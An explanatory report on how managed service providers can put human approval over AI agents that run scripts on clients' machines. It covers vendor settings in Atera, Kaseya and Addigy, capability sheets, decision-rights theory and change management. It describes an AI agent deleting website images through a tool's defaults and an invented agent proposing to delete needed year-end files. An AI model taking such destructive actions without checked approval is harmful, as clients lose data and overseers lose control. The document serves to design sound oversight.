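# Human approval of AI tools that run scripts or change clients' systems

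## What these tools do and who is involved

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs other organisations' computers under contract. Its work may cover infrastructure, software, support and security, and its customers range from small firms to operators of critical infrastructure. These services usually require privileged access to the customer's systems, according to *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), an advisory that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

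The software that providers use to manage clients' systems now has AI features that can run scripts, change settings and delete data on clients' machines. Human approval means that an authorized person agrees to these actions before they happen, either one at a time or several at once.

### One console, many machines

A provider's main instrument is a remote management tool. The trade calls it RMM, for remote monitoring and management. CISA's *JCDC Remote Monitoring and Management Cyber Defense Plan*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it as software on a machine that continuously monitors the machine's health and also allows remote administration with nobody sitting at it. In practice a small program on every laptop and server keeps a connection open to the provider's server, and the provider's staff see all the machines of all their clients on one screen. (Vendors often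 call that small program an "agent" too. It has nothing to do with AI.)

Much of the work on that screen is running scripts. A script is a text file of commands that a computer carries out in order without anyone typing them. A few lines can install a printer, reset a password or empty a folder. Commvault, a backup company, lists the steps for providers to install its software through Datto RMM, a widely used tool. Whether the software is going on one device or many, the provider opens the list of devices, selects the ones to include, clicks Quick Job, chooses the component to deploy and clicks Run.

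What a script can do depends on the account it runs under. Under an ordinary user's account, it can open that user's files and change that user's settings, but the operating system blocks most other actions. Remote management tools usually run scripts under the system account instead (SYSTEM on Windows, root on a Mac or a Linux server), where the operating system blocks little. Such a script can delete any user's files, remove programs, create new administrators, switch off many kinds of security software and erase the logs that record these actions. It cannot read an encrypted file whose key is stored elsewhere, but it can delete the file. Providers use the system account because they could not install updates without it.

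### One ticket from complaint to result

Providers receive work as tickets, each recording one request or fault. *10 AI Use Cases Driving Real MSP Productivity Gains Right Now* (Fairfield, June 2026) describes providers that use AI to categorise and route tickets and, in some cases, to resolve them. The following invented example shows the steps.

A bookkeeper at one of the provider's clients reports that her laptop will not save anything. An AI agent, a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, picks up the ticket. Each request it makes, such as running a command or deleting a file, is a tool call. The first call finds the laptop by name, the second shows that it has almost no free disk space, and the third lists the largest folders: 60 gigabytes of temporary files, and 35 gigabytes in a folder named "Export_old". So far the agent has only read information and has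 not changed anything on the laptop.

The agent writes its diagnosis (the disk is full) and proposes a script that empties both folders and reports the free space. If the provider has put an approval gate here, which holds an action until an authorised person approves it, the script waits. A technician, the provider's employee who works on tickets, opens the request. She happens to know that this client's accounting program keeps its year-end files in "Export_old", so she refuses the script and asks for one that leaves that folder alone. She approves the new version, which runs on the laptop for a few seconds and reports 60 gigabytes free. The agent copies this output into the ticket.

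If she had approved the original script, the output would have looked better, with 95 gigabytes free and no errors, and the bookkeeper would have been satisfied. Nobody would have noticed the loss until someone next needed the year-end files, because a job can report success even when its commands were the wrong ones.

Software for nearly all these steps is already available. The third-party *Kaseya Datto RMM Plugin* from agentskill.sh lets Anthropic's AI model Claude find a device, list the devices at a site, run a job and resolve an alert. A third-party connector listed on the directory site Glama fetches a job's status, its result on a given device and the text the script printed. An agent with tools like these can find a device, run a job on it and read the result without a technician, unless someone has built in a step that requires one.

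### The parties, and how far one action travels

The ticket involved three parties directly and one in the background. The vendor makes the software containing the AI feature and decides what the feature can do and which controls come with it, but knows nothing of "Export_old". The provider uses the software to run other organisations' systems, and its technicians see the request. The client owns the data and bears the loss. The end user, here the bookkeeper, may be the only person who knows what a folder is for, but she normally has no authority over the provider's tools.

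Contracts do not always specify whether the provider or the customer is responsible for a task. The NCSC advisory urges customers to have the contract assign each responsibility, such as hardening, detection and incident response, to one or the other. The contract should now also specify who is responsible for approving an AI agent's actions.

The provider's position in the middle also lets one mistake spread to many clients. The reach of an action is the number of machines and clients it can affect. The bookkeeper's script had a reach of one machine. If the agent had instead proposed the same clean-up for every machine with a full disk, the error would have affected every client that keeps something valuable in a folder whose name doesn't suggest it. An organisation's own IT department can make the same mistake, but the damage stays within that organisation.

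Security agencies have worried about this arrangement for years, mostly because of attackers. The joint advisory warns that an intruder can use one vulnerable provider to get into many victims' networks, and CISA describes footholds in providers' servers that lead to thousands of customer networks. A mistaken job goes through the same channel with valid credentials, so it needs no break-in. Some of the remedies for attacks therefore apply to mistakes too. The advisory tells providers to keep customers' data separate and never to reuse administrator credentials across customers. An AI agent that holds a single key to every client's machines goes against the spirit of both recommendations.

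A recent case shows how much can depend on one remote management console, although it did not involve AI. *N-able Takes N-central Offline as Researcher Drops Over 30 Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the vendor N-able took its remote management product N-central offline in November 2026. A researcher had published more than 30 previously unknown flaws that attackers could use to run code, steal credentials and create administrator accounts. ChannelBuzz.ca's *The Buzz* (2026) reports that a fix on 10 November let N-able bring its hosted servers back, and that a further fix covered 17 catalogued vulnerabilities and left providers who host N-central themselves with more patching to do.

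### The invented provider in figures

Suppose the invented provider has 40 clients and 2,500 machines, or about 62 machines per client. Its AI agent proposes 400 actions a day.

| What the action does | Actions a day | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | 300 | List the largest folders on a laptop |
| Makes a routine change that a technician can undo | 80 | Change a power setting |
| Makes a change that is hard to undo | 20 | Delete a folder |

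Over an eight-hour day, 400 proposals average one every 72 seconds. The 100 that change something arrive about every five minutes, and the 20 of those that are hard to undo, which would include the bookkeeper's script, arrive every 24 minutes. The other 300 only read data and leave the machines unchanged, but they still carry some risk because a read can send a client's payroll file to the company that runs the AI model.

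### Three levels at which a person can say yes

"A human approves it" can mean any of three decisions, which differ in how often a person makes them and how much that person can see at the time.

Activation means switching the AI feature on for a given client. The invented provider makes at most 40 such decisions, one per client, and might not revisit them for months. The person deciding sees a description of the feature but no actual script.

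A standing rule sets in advance whether a kind of action runs automatically, waits for a person's approval or is refused. For example, a rule might allow deletions in temporary folders. It takes a minute to write, and it allows every future script of that kind to run, though nobody will ever read most of them.

The technician approved a single action. She was deciding whether to run one script on one laptop, and her approval covers nothing else.

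Approval at one level does not count as approval at another. A client that agreed to activate the feature has not agreed to lose its year-end files, and a technician who may approve a clean-up script may not, on that basis, switch the feature on for a new client. The standing rules do, however, determine how many individual actions need approval. If the hypothetical provider lets the agent read data without approval but requires approval for every change, its technicians get 100 requests a day. If only changes that are hard to undo need approval, they get 20. If a rule lets everything run, they get none, and the provider could still truthfully tell its clients that a person had approved the way the agent works. Anyone told that a human approves the agent's actions should therefore ask at which level.

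### What vendors offer in late 2026

Kaseya, the vendor of Datto RMM, has gone furthest this autumn in opening its products to outside AI tools. *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that on 17 November the company launched early access to servers that connect AI tools such as Claude to three of its products: Autotask, which holds tickets, IT Glue, which holds documentation, and Datto RMM. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which an AI program calls tools in other software. The launch also includes 17 pre-built skills, which Kaseya (2026) describes as ready-to-use workflows for common technician tasks. For now, the provider chooses its own AI tool and the vendor supplies the connection. Kaseya plans to change this in 2027 with an "Agent Center", whose agents the company itself will build, test and stand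 behind.

Early uses tend to involve reading data. In Kaseya's own example, the Australian provider Inspired IT has a scheduled run every Monday that pulls data from Autotask and Datto RMM and builds a meeting pack for each department. Matt Rose, who heads the Florida provider Tech Rage IT, told Fairfield that the time he spends looking for things in Autotask is "ridiculous". He would welcome a server that could help him find the data "and action on that", which would go beyond reading.

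How much a technician will have to approve is less clear, because Kaseya has described its agents in different ways. In June, *Kaseya opens Intelligence platform to Claude, Copilot* (Salivio, 2026) reported the company's account of agents that would suggest remedies and carry them out "with technician approval". Two months later, Kaseya (2026) announced a platform that triages tickets, contains threats and verifies backups "without manual intervention". The two descriptions may well be compatible, since sorting tickets and checking backups are less risky than repairing a machine. Containing a threat is riskier, because it can mean cutting a machine off from the network during the working day. A provider cannot tell from either phrase which actions will need approval, and has to check the settings.

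Addigy, whose software manages Apple devices, gives more detail. According to its help page, its MCP server, still in beta, has roughly 240 tools. The agent signs in with a key and can never do more than the key's permissions allow, so those permissions act as a standing rule that blocks everything else. Operations that change or delete data need confirmation first. The server requests it through Elicitation, a protocol feature that lets a server have the AI program ask its user a question. If the program doesn't support Elicitation, the server denies the operation. The help page is unclear about who confirms. One passage requires "your confirmation", while in another the tools "ask your agent to confirm the action". The first wording means a person must approve the operation, but the second might allow it to go ahead without one, and a provider would have to test this with the AI program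 it uses.

Addigy also expects customers to relax their controls over time. Its founder, Jason Dettbarn, told Fairfield (2026), in *Addigy Launches AI-Powered Suite To Automate Apple Device Management For MSPs*, that they can begin "with a human in the loop" and "then sort of crank up what they do". Customers would do this by rewriting their standing rules so that fewer actions wait for approval. That decision has a larger effect than any single approval, but customers can easily make it without noticing, by adding one convenient exception after another.

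Other vendors are releasing similar tools. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *PDQ launches MCP server for AI endpoint management* that PDQ opened early access in August to a server that lets users trigger software deployments from Claude or Microsoft Copilot. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) added a connector for the device manager Automox to its directory. The connector has 133 tools and a read-only mode. In that mode, the invented provider's agent could still perform its 300 reads but not its other 100 actions.

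### Pressure to let agents run

The push to use these tools comes partly from providers, who, in Dettbarn's words to Fairfield, will have to "do more with less people", and partly from their clients. Millward (2026), in *ThreatLocker Exec*, reported from an industry conference in October that demand had grown over the previous six months until customers were pressing providers to allow AI tools to run. The report relies on one company, ThreatLocker, a security vendor whose product chief, Rob Allen, was there to recommend blocking everything by default and permitting exceptions. Still, his warning that "these tools have access to everything you have access to" is sound, and a provider's technician has access to 2,500 machines. Corey Kirkendoll, who runs a provider in Texas, told Millward that his firm now includes AI detection and policy enforcement in its service for all clients, because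 the risk would otherwise fall on the firm.

Much of Allen's talk concerned tools that clients' employees want to use themselves, such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a client presses its provider to unblock Claude on staff laptops, the provider cannot treat that request as approval for an agent that deletes files on those laptops with system privileges.

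## Listing what the feature can do

Before a provider asks anyone to approve an AI feature, someone has to write down what the feature can do on clients' machines. This section calls the result a capability sheet. It takes up one page per feature and has six main entries:

1. Every action the feature can take, in words a client would understand.
2. The account each action runs under.
3. The machines each action can reach, and whether one call can affect several of them.
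4. The people and events that can start an action. An email or an alert counts as much as a technician.
5. The defaults: the actions that work without anyone enabling them, and the options a tool uses when the caller doesn't choose any.
6. Whatever else activation switches on, such as another program on the client's machines.

The vendor's help pages are enough for a first draft of the sheet. The person filling it in saves a dated copy of each page, then activates the feature for a test client, which is a spare laptop with no real data on it. Comparing the laptop's programs and settings before and after shows what activation changed. Running each tool once with its default options shows what it does without further instructions. Anything still unclear goes on the sheet as "unknown", because readers tend to take a blank entry for a "no".

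### Activation in Atera

Atera sells remote management and ticketing software with two AI assistants, and each needs its own sheet. Robin interacts directly with clients' employees and can act on their machines, while AI Copilot assists the provider's technicians.

A provider can activate Robin for one client at a time or for all of them at once, according to Atera's *AI Center* help page on settings. Activating it individually lets the provider start with a single client and leave out any that have refused. Activating it for all clients would take the invented provider one step instead of 40, but it would include those that had refused or never answered.

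Activation also enables Atera's Helpdesk agent on all of that customer's Windows devices. This "agent" is an ordinary program that employees use to open tickets, and Atera says each ticket includes a screen capture. An employee who reports a fault with the payroll open may therefore send an image of the payroll too. On accounts with Robin, the program can also look up who uses an unassigned machine and assign it to that person. According to Atera's *Robin* page, the built-in actions work as soon as a user has an assigned device, so a single activation might give Robin machines to act on.

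Atera's pages conflict on whether technicians must activate the Helpdesk agent manually. In its FAQ on the agent, Atera says they must do so on each device. But the same FAQ has an entry for cases where the agent activated "without consent", which Atera attributes to a possible platform issue. A provider can check what happens by activating Robin for its test client.

Atera has also removed a tab from the settings page. An older Italian copy shows that the tab had one switch for seven actions: logging out, locking, restarting or shutting down a computer, and resetting a local password, an Azure AD password or Azure AD's multi-factor authentication. The provider could limit these actions to chosen customers, or leave the customer list blank to allow them for all. It could not allow only some of the seven, but it could give a client Robin's advice without any of them. Atera now leaves the built-in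 actions to Robin, so the provider has "nothing to turn on per action".

This saves the provider some setup, but leaves no option between going without Robin and having it with everything built in. The provider can get close to such an option by leaving a client's machines unassigned. According to Atera, Robin then falls back on general and cloud-based answers or may not respond. The Helpdesk agent could undo this by assigning the machines automatically.

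Some other products have finer controls. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* describes a security assistant whose administrators can enable or disable each built-in action and choose whether it needs approval. HCL Software's *AI Feature Enablement* describes switching individual AI features on or off for a specific company. A provider choosing software can reasonably ask for both kinds of control.

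Marketing answers are a poor source for the sheet. In written answers to questions left over from an event this year, Atera says Robin can take "thousands of actions" and performs only those the IT team has approved in advance. But the help pages describe no approval for the built-in actions beyond activation.

AI Copilot needs no activation. Atera now includes it in every plan and turns it on automatically when an older account moves to current pricing, so a provider may have it without anyone choosing it. Its limits are tighter than Robin's in some respects. The technician must confirm before it changes a device, except for a few quick actions such as clearing the DNS cache. According to Atera's *AI Copilot's capabilities*, it acts on one device at a time and only with the technician's own permissions. Those permissions can be wide, because a role covers all customers unless an administrator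 limits it, as Atera's *Roles and permissions* explains. An administrator can also use AI Copilot to change other technicians' roles and reset their multi-factor authentication, so its sheet has to cover the provider's own controls as well as clients' machines.

### Scripts and what can start them

The provider can add its own scripts to Robin's built-in actions. A technician opens a script and turns on "Enable for AI assistants", which makes it available to AI Copilot, and then "Enable for Robin". Atera offers no way to enable a script for Robin without also enabling it for AI Copilot. The technician also chooses whether the script runs on users' devices, on one specific device or on the domain controller. The domain controller is the server that checks sign-ins for a client's whole Windows network, so a bad script there could lock everyone out.

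A script enabled in this way is fixed, so a technician can read and test it beforehand. This is safer than letting an agent write a new script each time, but the provider no longer judges whether the script suits each case. Robin chooses scripts by their descriptions, so a sound script with a vague description can run for the wrong request. For example, the script that nearly deleted the invented bookkeeper's year-end files could accurately be described as "Frees disk space".

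Another setting, "Require user confirmation", makes the script wait until the machine's user approves it. Atera suggests turning it off for harmless scripts, such as one that only tests the connection. It is worth keeping on for deletions if the request names the folder instead of showing a line of code, because the bookkeeper may know what the folder is for.

The account a script runs under is a separate choice. Scripts that AI Copilot writes in a chat run as System unless the technician asks for the logged-in user, according to Atera's *AI Copilot* page on its script generator. For scripts made on the Scripts page, the technician can select either. Running as System lets a script install software, while running as the logged-in user largely limits the damage from a mistake to that user's files. If the device is offline, AI Copilot can keep a script queued for up to a month. That helps with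 travelling laptops, but the machine may have changed by the time the script runs. One cautious default is that a script saved from a chat isn't available to Robin until someone makes it available.

Employees can reach Robin through the customer portal, email, Slack, Teams or a web widget. A provider can exclude an address, but only for email, and Atera warns that an excluded executive can still reach Robin through the other channels. Some events also trigger Robin without a request. For example, Atera says that when failed sign-ins lock someone out of a computer, Robin contacts that person and starts the recovery process.

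An employee normally has to enter a code from a text message before Robin changes anything for them. Atera skips this step if a technician assigned the device from the console, which leaves the provider without that check on who is asking.

Playbooks need their own lines on the sheet. A playbook is a workflow that a technician describes in plain language and Robin follows when a matching request arrives. Playbooks can run scripts, install software and look up a machine's password for an employee, according to Atera's *AI Center Playbooks*. Atera saves new playbooks as disabled and flags steps that Robin can't carry out, but a technician can enable a playbook with those warnings still showing.

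### Why a list of tool names is not enough

Atera gives technicians separate permissions for editing the Windows registry, stopping services, transferring files and restarting machines. It also has a "Terminal access" permission, which lets a technician type commands that can edit the registry, stop a service or restart the machine. Removing the registry permission therefore achieves little while the technician keeps terminal access.

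The same goes for an AI agent. Atera says Robin can take "actions to change device state and run remote commands". A general "run command" tool can do everything else on the list, limited only by the account it runs under and the machines it can reach. Counting tools is therefore misleading. Addigy's server has roughly 240, but a server with a single tool that runs any command as the system account could do more damage than 240 narrow ones.

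Connections to other software make the list harder to keep complete. Robin can use outside MCP servers, and Atera's *AI Center Model Context Protocol MCP integrations* warns that "there's no per-tool control in Atera", so Robin can call any tool the server implements. If the server's owner adds a tool later, Robin can call it without any change in Atera's settings. Each user must authorise the connection, and that user's permissions in the other system still apply. Atera advises providers who build their own server to start with read-only tools and leave out destructive operations.

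Even a narrow tool can do more than its name suggests. *AI Agents on Client Sites* (Dubey, 2026) describes an incident on 29 November at Wbcom Designs, a firm that builds websites. An AI agent that publishes blog posts called one of the firm's own tools with its default settings. By default, the tool deleted a post's old featured image, a setting Dubey calls "wrong for that caller." It deleted the images from ten posts that also used them as banners, leaving the posts ready to publish with broken pictures.

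A more careful approver might not have prevented this. As Dubey points out, someone who approves a plan to "replace the featured image" also unknowingly approves the deletion, which the plan doesn't mention. So the sheet should record what a tool does when the caller sets no options. "Replace featured image" would become "adds the new image and permanently deletes the old one, even if a page still uses it".

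### The invented provider's capability sheet

The provider and its software are both invented, though some of the software's settings resemble Atera's. The provider filled in this sheet before asking its 40 clients for consent.

| Entry | What the invented provider recorded |
|---|---|
| Feature | Ticket agent in the remote management tool |
| Checked | 4 December 2026, against saved help pages and on a spare laptop |
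| Actions that only read | Find a machine; show free disk space; list folders and file names; read a script's output |
| Actions that change something | Restart a service or a machine; change a power setting; install software from the provider's list; empty temporary folders |
| Action that contains all the others | "Run script" carries out any commands the agent writes. It could delete any user's files, create an administrator or switch off security software |
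| Account | System, for every action |
| Machines | One per call, with no limit on calls. One key opens all 2,500 machines of all 40 clients, servers included |
| Who or what can start it | A client's employee, by portal, chat or email; a technician; a low-disk alert, with nobody asking |
| On by default | Every action above. "Empty temporary folders" deletes permanently unless the call asks for the recycle bin |
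| What else activation switches on | A helpdesk program on all the client's Windows machines, which adds a picture of the screen to each ticket |
| Data that leaves the client | File names, script output and screen pictures go to the company that runs the AI model |
| What the provider can switch off | The whole feature, client by client; "run script", for all clients at once; no other action singly |
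| Longest delay | A script can wait 30 days for an offline machine |
| Unknown | Whether a waiting script still runs after the provider switches the feature off |

Two entries point to changes the provider should make before any client sees the sheet. Giving each client a separate key would cut the number of machines one key can reach from 2,500 to about 62. A wrapper around the clean-up tool could make it always use the recycle bin. The provider can then use the corrected sheet to sort the actions by risk and write its consent forms.

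### Changes that make the sheet out of date

A vendor can make the sheet wrong by changing the feature, even if the provider changes no settings. The most serious changes affect when an action waits for a person's approval. In July, according to Atera's *Release Notes* (2026), playbooks began to run high-risk and critical-risk actions automatically instead of pausing for the end user's approval. Atera reasons that the playbook itself authorises these actions. A provider that still wants a person to approve them has to add an approval step to the playbook.

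Other changes affect who can configure the feature and what it can reach. In June, Atera let administrators give other staff access to the AI settings, and in August it connected Robin to Microsoft Intune, a service for managing devices. The provider should also recheck the sheet when a vendor adds a built-in action, changes a tool's default, removes a switch or bundles an AI feature into an existing plan. Robin was called "IT Autopilot" until June, so a search for the old name may miss later changes.

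Release notes may not cover every change. Atera tells customers that Robin's capabilities improve continuously "without any action on your side". The invented provider therefore repeats its test on the spare laptop every three months and after any announced change.

Atera promised "mandatory technician approval for high-risk scripts and code" in an earlier version of its security answers, the *Robin IT Autopilot Security Compliance FAQ*. A later version, the *Robin Security Compliance FAQ*, no longer includes that answer. Atera may well have kept the control and only shortened the page. A provider that has repeated the promise to its clients should ask Atera in writing whether it still holds, and attach its saved, dated copy of the old page.

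## Deciding who decides what

Once the capability sheet is complete, the provider has to decide who may approve each part of it. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and take it, with the power to enforce the decision. If a client emails its provider to ask for no deletions, but nobody turns that request into a setting, the client doesn't hold a decision right.

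A person may have a claim to make a decision because they know most about it or because they lose if it goes wrong. Both reasons favour the same person in a shop run by its owner, but they often favour different people when a provider works for clients.

### Knowledge and loss

Jensen and Meckling distinguish knowledge that is easy to pass on, such as a price, from knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as the quirks of a particular machine. Knowledge counts as transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Decisions go better when the person with the right to decide also has the relevant knowledge. An organisation can arrange this by moving the knowledge to the person who decides, or by moving the right to decide to the person who knows.

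In the invented example of the bookkeeper's folder, anyone at the client could have told the technician in one sentence that "Export_old" held the year-end files. As Jensen and Meckling point out, however, such facts seem easy to pass on only in hindsight. Nobody knew beforehand that this one would matter, so the client would have had to explain every folder on every machine. But once the AI agent proposes to delete a specific folder, the provider can ask about only that folder.

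Moving the right to decide has a different drawback, because the new holder may want something else. Jensen and Meckling describe a chief executive passing a decision down the hierarchy. Each step brings it closer to people with better information, but also to people whose aims differ more from the chief executive's. The best level is the one where a further step down would do as much harm through differing aims as good through better information. Even there, the firm makes some bad decisions because of poor information and some because of differing aims.

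A provider and its client also have different aims. A technician wants a shorter ticket queue, which usually suits the client. But if she deletes the wrong folder, the client loses its accounts, while the provider at worst loses one of its 40 clients.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, studied organisations, from large companies to mutual savings banks, in which the people who make decisions bear little of the financial result. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argue that these organisations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a decision don't also ratify and monitor it. An owner who bears the whole loss can safely do all four. An AI agent that proposes a script and runs it bears none of the loss, so a person has to ratify the script and monitor the result.

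The law of agency gives the party with something to lose a similar role. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an American restatement of that law, under which an agent acts with the principal's assent and "subject to the principal's right of control". They advise against applying these rules directly to AI agents, which are software. The rules are more useful here as a comparison for the relationship between client and provider. Whether a provider is legally its client's agent depends on the facts and the contract, but a client that hires someone to run its computers should keep the right to stop them.

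### Authority in name only

Giving someone a right does not ensure that they can use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They model a superior and a subordinate choosing a project:

1. The subordinate investigates the possible projects. If he learns enough, he recommends the one he likes best.
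2. The superior chooses how much effort to put into finding out for herself.
3. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, whatever he recommended. She then has both kinds of authority.
4. If she doesn't, she cannot tell a good recommendation from a poor one. Picking another project would be a guess and might turn out much worse, while his choice has some chance of suiting her. Her best course is to approve it, and real authority passes to him.

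Before accounting for her effort, the superior can expect E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B. Here B is the value to her of her best project, E is the chance that she learns enough, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and α is the share of B she can expect from the project he prefers. As E falls towards zero, the amount she can expect approaches e × α × B, which depends on what the subordinate knows and how closely his aims match hers.

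Overload and urgency both lower E. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each, and one who must decide quickly can only check briefly. The invented provider's technicians have both problems if they must approve all 100 changes a day.

An AI agent can make the problem worse than it is in Aghion and Tirole's model. They assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing says so and recommends no project. The bookkeeper's AI agent had no information about "Export_old" and still proposed emptying it. The basic version of the model also assumes that approving a recommendation never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, but a deletion can.

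Suppose 95 of every 100 proposed deletions are right, and each right one saves 15 minutes. Approving them all unread saves time overall only if a wrong one takes less than 19 times as long to fix, or four and three-quarter hours. Rebuilding a year's accounts takes longer. But the technician saves the 15 minutes and the client has to deal with the mistake, so she can approve everything unread and still do well by her own measures, at least until a client complains.

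In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would cause a loss, even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority. She can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her information that rules those projects out. An approver who can't judge whether a folder is safe to delete can likewise refuse the deletion until someone shows that nobody needs the folder. This only works if her manager accepts "I can't tell" as a reason to refuse.

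### The MIT matrix

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, examines how companies divide decisions between people and AI. It draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly data determines the answer) and risk (the consequences of getting it wrong). It also splits each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

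| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | How people and AI share it | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts and learns within a frame set in advance; a human process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the limits, monitor the AI and handle exceptions; a human risk owner has authority to change the system | Upgrading a customer's plan |
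| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI frame the task together; people monitor the work and learn from it | Drafting campaign ideas |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives frame the decision and own the learning; AI supplies analysis and options | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The matrix helps to explain the mistake on the bookkeeper's laptop. Emptying a large folder on a full disk was highly ambiguous, because disk-space figures can't show whether anyone needs the files. The AI agent couldn't detect that ambiguity, so a person should classify the agent's actions in advance, preferably someone who has asked the client what its data is for.

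Two of One NZ's practices would suit a provider. Its leaders set one constraint that no agent could break, which was never to get a price wrong for a customer. A client could set its provider a similar constraint, such as never deleting anything from the accounts folder. One NZ also requires every agent to have a named business owner, accountable for the results, before it is deployed. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled the company's finances, and a finance leader in the AI team managed it day to day.

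Sebastian and colleagues offer a framework built from interviews and illustrated mainly by one company. They don't test whether companies that follow it make fewer mistakes. They write for leaders who set the risk tolerance of their own business. A provider that set the risk tolerance alone would be choosing how much of its clients' data to put at risk, so it needs to involve another party before using the matrix.

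### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Providers already have a system for approving changes. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, sorts them into three types, which ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024) defines. A standard change is common, low-risk and authorised in advance, with repeatable steps and a history of success. An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, for example to deal with a major incident. A normal change is anything else and needs two levels of approval. The second often comes from a change advisory board, made up of technical and business representatives who review proposed changes.

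A standing rule that lets an action run is much like a standard change. A fixed clean-up script that technicians have tested can qualify. A script that an AI agent has just written has no history of success, however many similar scripts have worked, so it should count as a normal change until someone has read it.

Change management also separates the person who proposes a change from the person who approves it. With an AI agent, the provider first has to work out who proposed the action. If the bookkeeper reports a full disk and the agent writes a script, a technician can approve it as an independent reviewer. If the technician asked the agent for the script, she would be approving her own request, so a colleague should decide instead.

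Under ITIL 4, the "change authority" that approves a change can be a team, a peer reviewer, a business stakeholder or an automated check, depending on the risk, according to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*. Not every change therefore needs to go to a board. ITIL Version 5 came out this year with the older practice guides unchanged. Updates were due in the second half of 2026, with material on AI for selected practices, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*.

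Boards that review changes may also have authority in name only. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the United Kingdom's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the boards were rubber-stamping, since staff may hold back proposals they expect the board to reject, as Aghion and Tirole warn. Major changes are also harder to make, which may partly explain their higher incident rate. Still, a board that has never rejected a change should be able to explain why.

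### Decisions and parties at the invented provider

The invented provider has named its service manager as the feature's owner, and she divided the decisions as shown below. The AI agent can propose an action and carry out an approved one, but it cannot make any of these decisions.

| Decision | Vendor | Provider | Client | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: whether the feature is on offer | Decides whether to sell it, and with which controls | Decides whether to offer it to clients | No part | No part |
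| Activation: switching it on for one client | Supplies a switch that starts in the "off" position | Proposes, then carries out the client's answer | Decides | Receives notice |
| Permitted kinds of action | Supplies the controls | Proposes a list and can forbid anything on it | Decides what stays on the list | No part |
| Working hours: when changes may run | No part | Decides when technicians are there to approve | Decides when its machines may change | Can postpone a restart |
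| Single actions | No part | Decides, through a technician who didn't request the action | Answers questions about its data | Answers questions about the machine |
| Emergencies | Warns of faults in the product | Duty technician decides, within the client's limits | Sets the limits in advance and hears within an hour | Hears what happened |
| Shutdown | Can stop the feature for everyone | Any technician can stop it for one client or all | Can stop it for itself at any time | Can ask a technician to stop it |

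**Availability.** The vendor can keep a feature off the market because it knows how the feature works, and the provider can keep it out of its service because it knows whether its staff can supervise it. Neither can use that right to make the client's decision. A vendor that ships a feature already switched on in practice decides whether it is activated, even if the contract leaves that decision to the client. Atera did something close to this when it turned on AI Copilot for accounts moving to its current pricing.

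The client should decide whether to activate a feature, because it bears most of the loss and the decision comes up rarely enough that it can take its time. The provider knows more about the feature and should make a recommendation. It shouldn't treat the client's silence as an answer, because who may consent is a separate question from what counts as consent.

**Permitted kinds of action.** The provider and the client share this decision because the provider can tell which actions are technically dangerous and the client can tell which would hurt its business. Either can forbid a kind of action, but both must agree to permit one, so a technician who is tired of approving clean-ups can't add an exception alone.

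As the capability sheet shows, the provider can't switch off a single action in the invented software for one client. If a client struck "empty temporary folders" off its list, it would have no decision right in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because the software would go on emptying them. The provider has to build its own block for that client or admit that the client can only accept all the actions or none.

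**Working hours.** Only the client knows when it can spare a computer, and the provider knows when a technician is on duty. An accountant's office, for example, may be quiet in August but unable to spare a laptop in January. A change that needs approval must wait until both the computer and a technician are available.

A technician decides whether to approve each change that is hard to undo, because she can read the script. Most client contacts can't, and they may take hours to reply. They could handle the volume, since 20 such changes a day come to one per client every two days. The technician still asks the client before permanently deleting anything outside a temporary folder, so she doesn't have to guess which folders matter.

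One named technician decides each request. Adding a second technician may help less than it seems, because each can leave the checking to the other. Aghion and Tirole find this effect when several superiors share the benefit of a decision, unless checking becomes steeply harder for each of them alone.

Some individual actions could run first and be reviewed afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation", where the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can still reverse the decision at some loss. This suits a change to a power setting but not a permanent deletion, which the technician can't reverse without a backup.

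**Emergencies.** Suppose malicious software starts spreading through a client's network at three in the morning. The duty technician can't wait for the client's office manager to wake up, but a hurried check is likely to be a poor one. The client therefore agrees in advance that the technician may isolate machines and lock accounts, since she can undo both, but that permanent deletions must still wait for the manager.

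Organisations with formal change rules allow similar shortcuts. UNT System's *Change Enablement*, the standard of a Texas university system, requires one approval for an emergency change, which staff may obtain and document up to 24 business hours afterwards. That may be acceptable for isolating a laptop, but it is far too late for deleting files. Staff can also label too many changes as emergencies. In the FCA's review, emergencies made up 3% to 5% of changes, but almost 20% at some firms. The invented provider's service manager checks the proportion every month, because labelling a daily change an "emergency" is a way to avoid approval.

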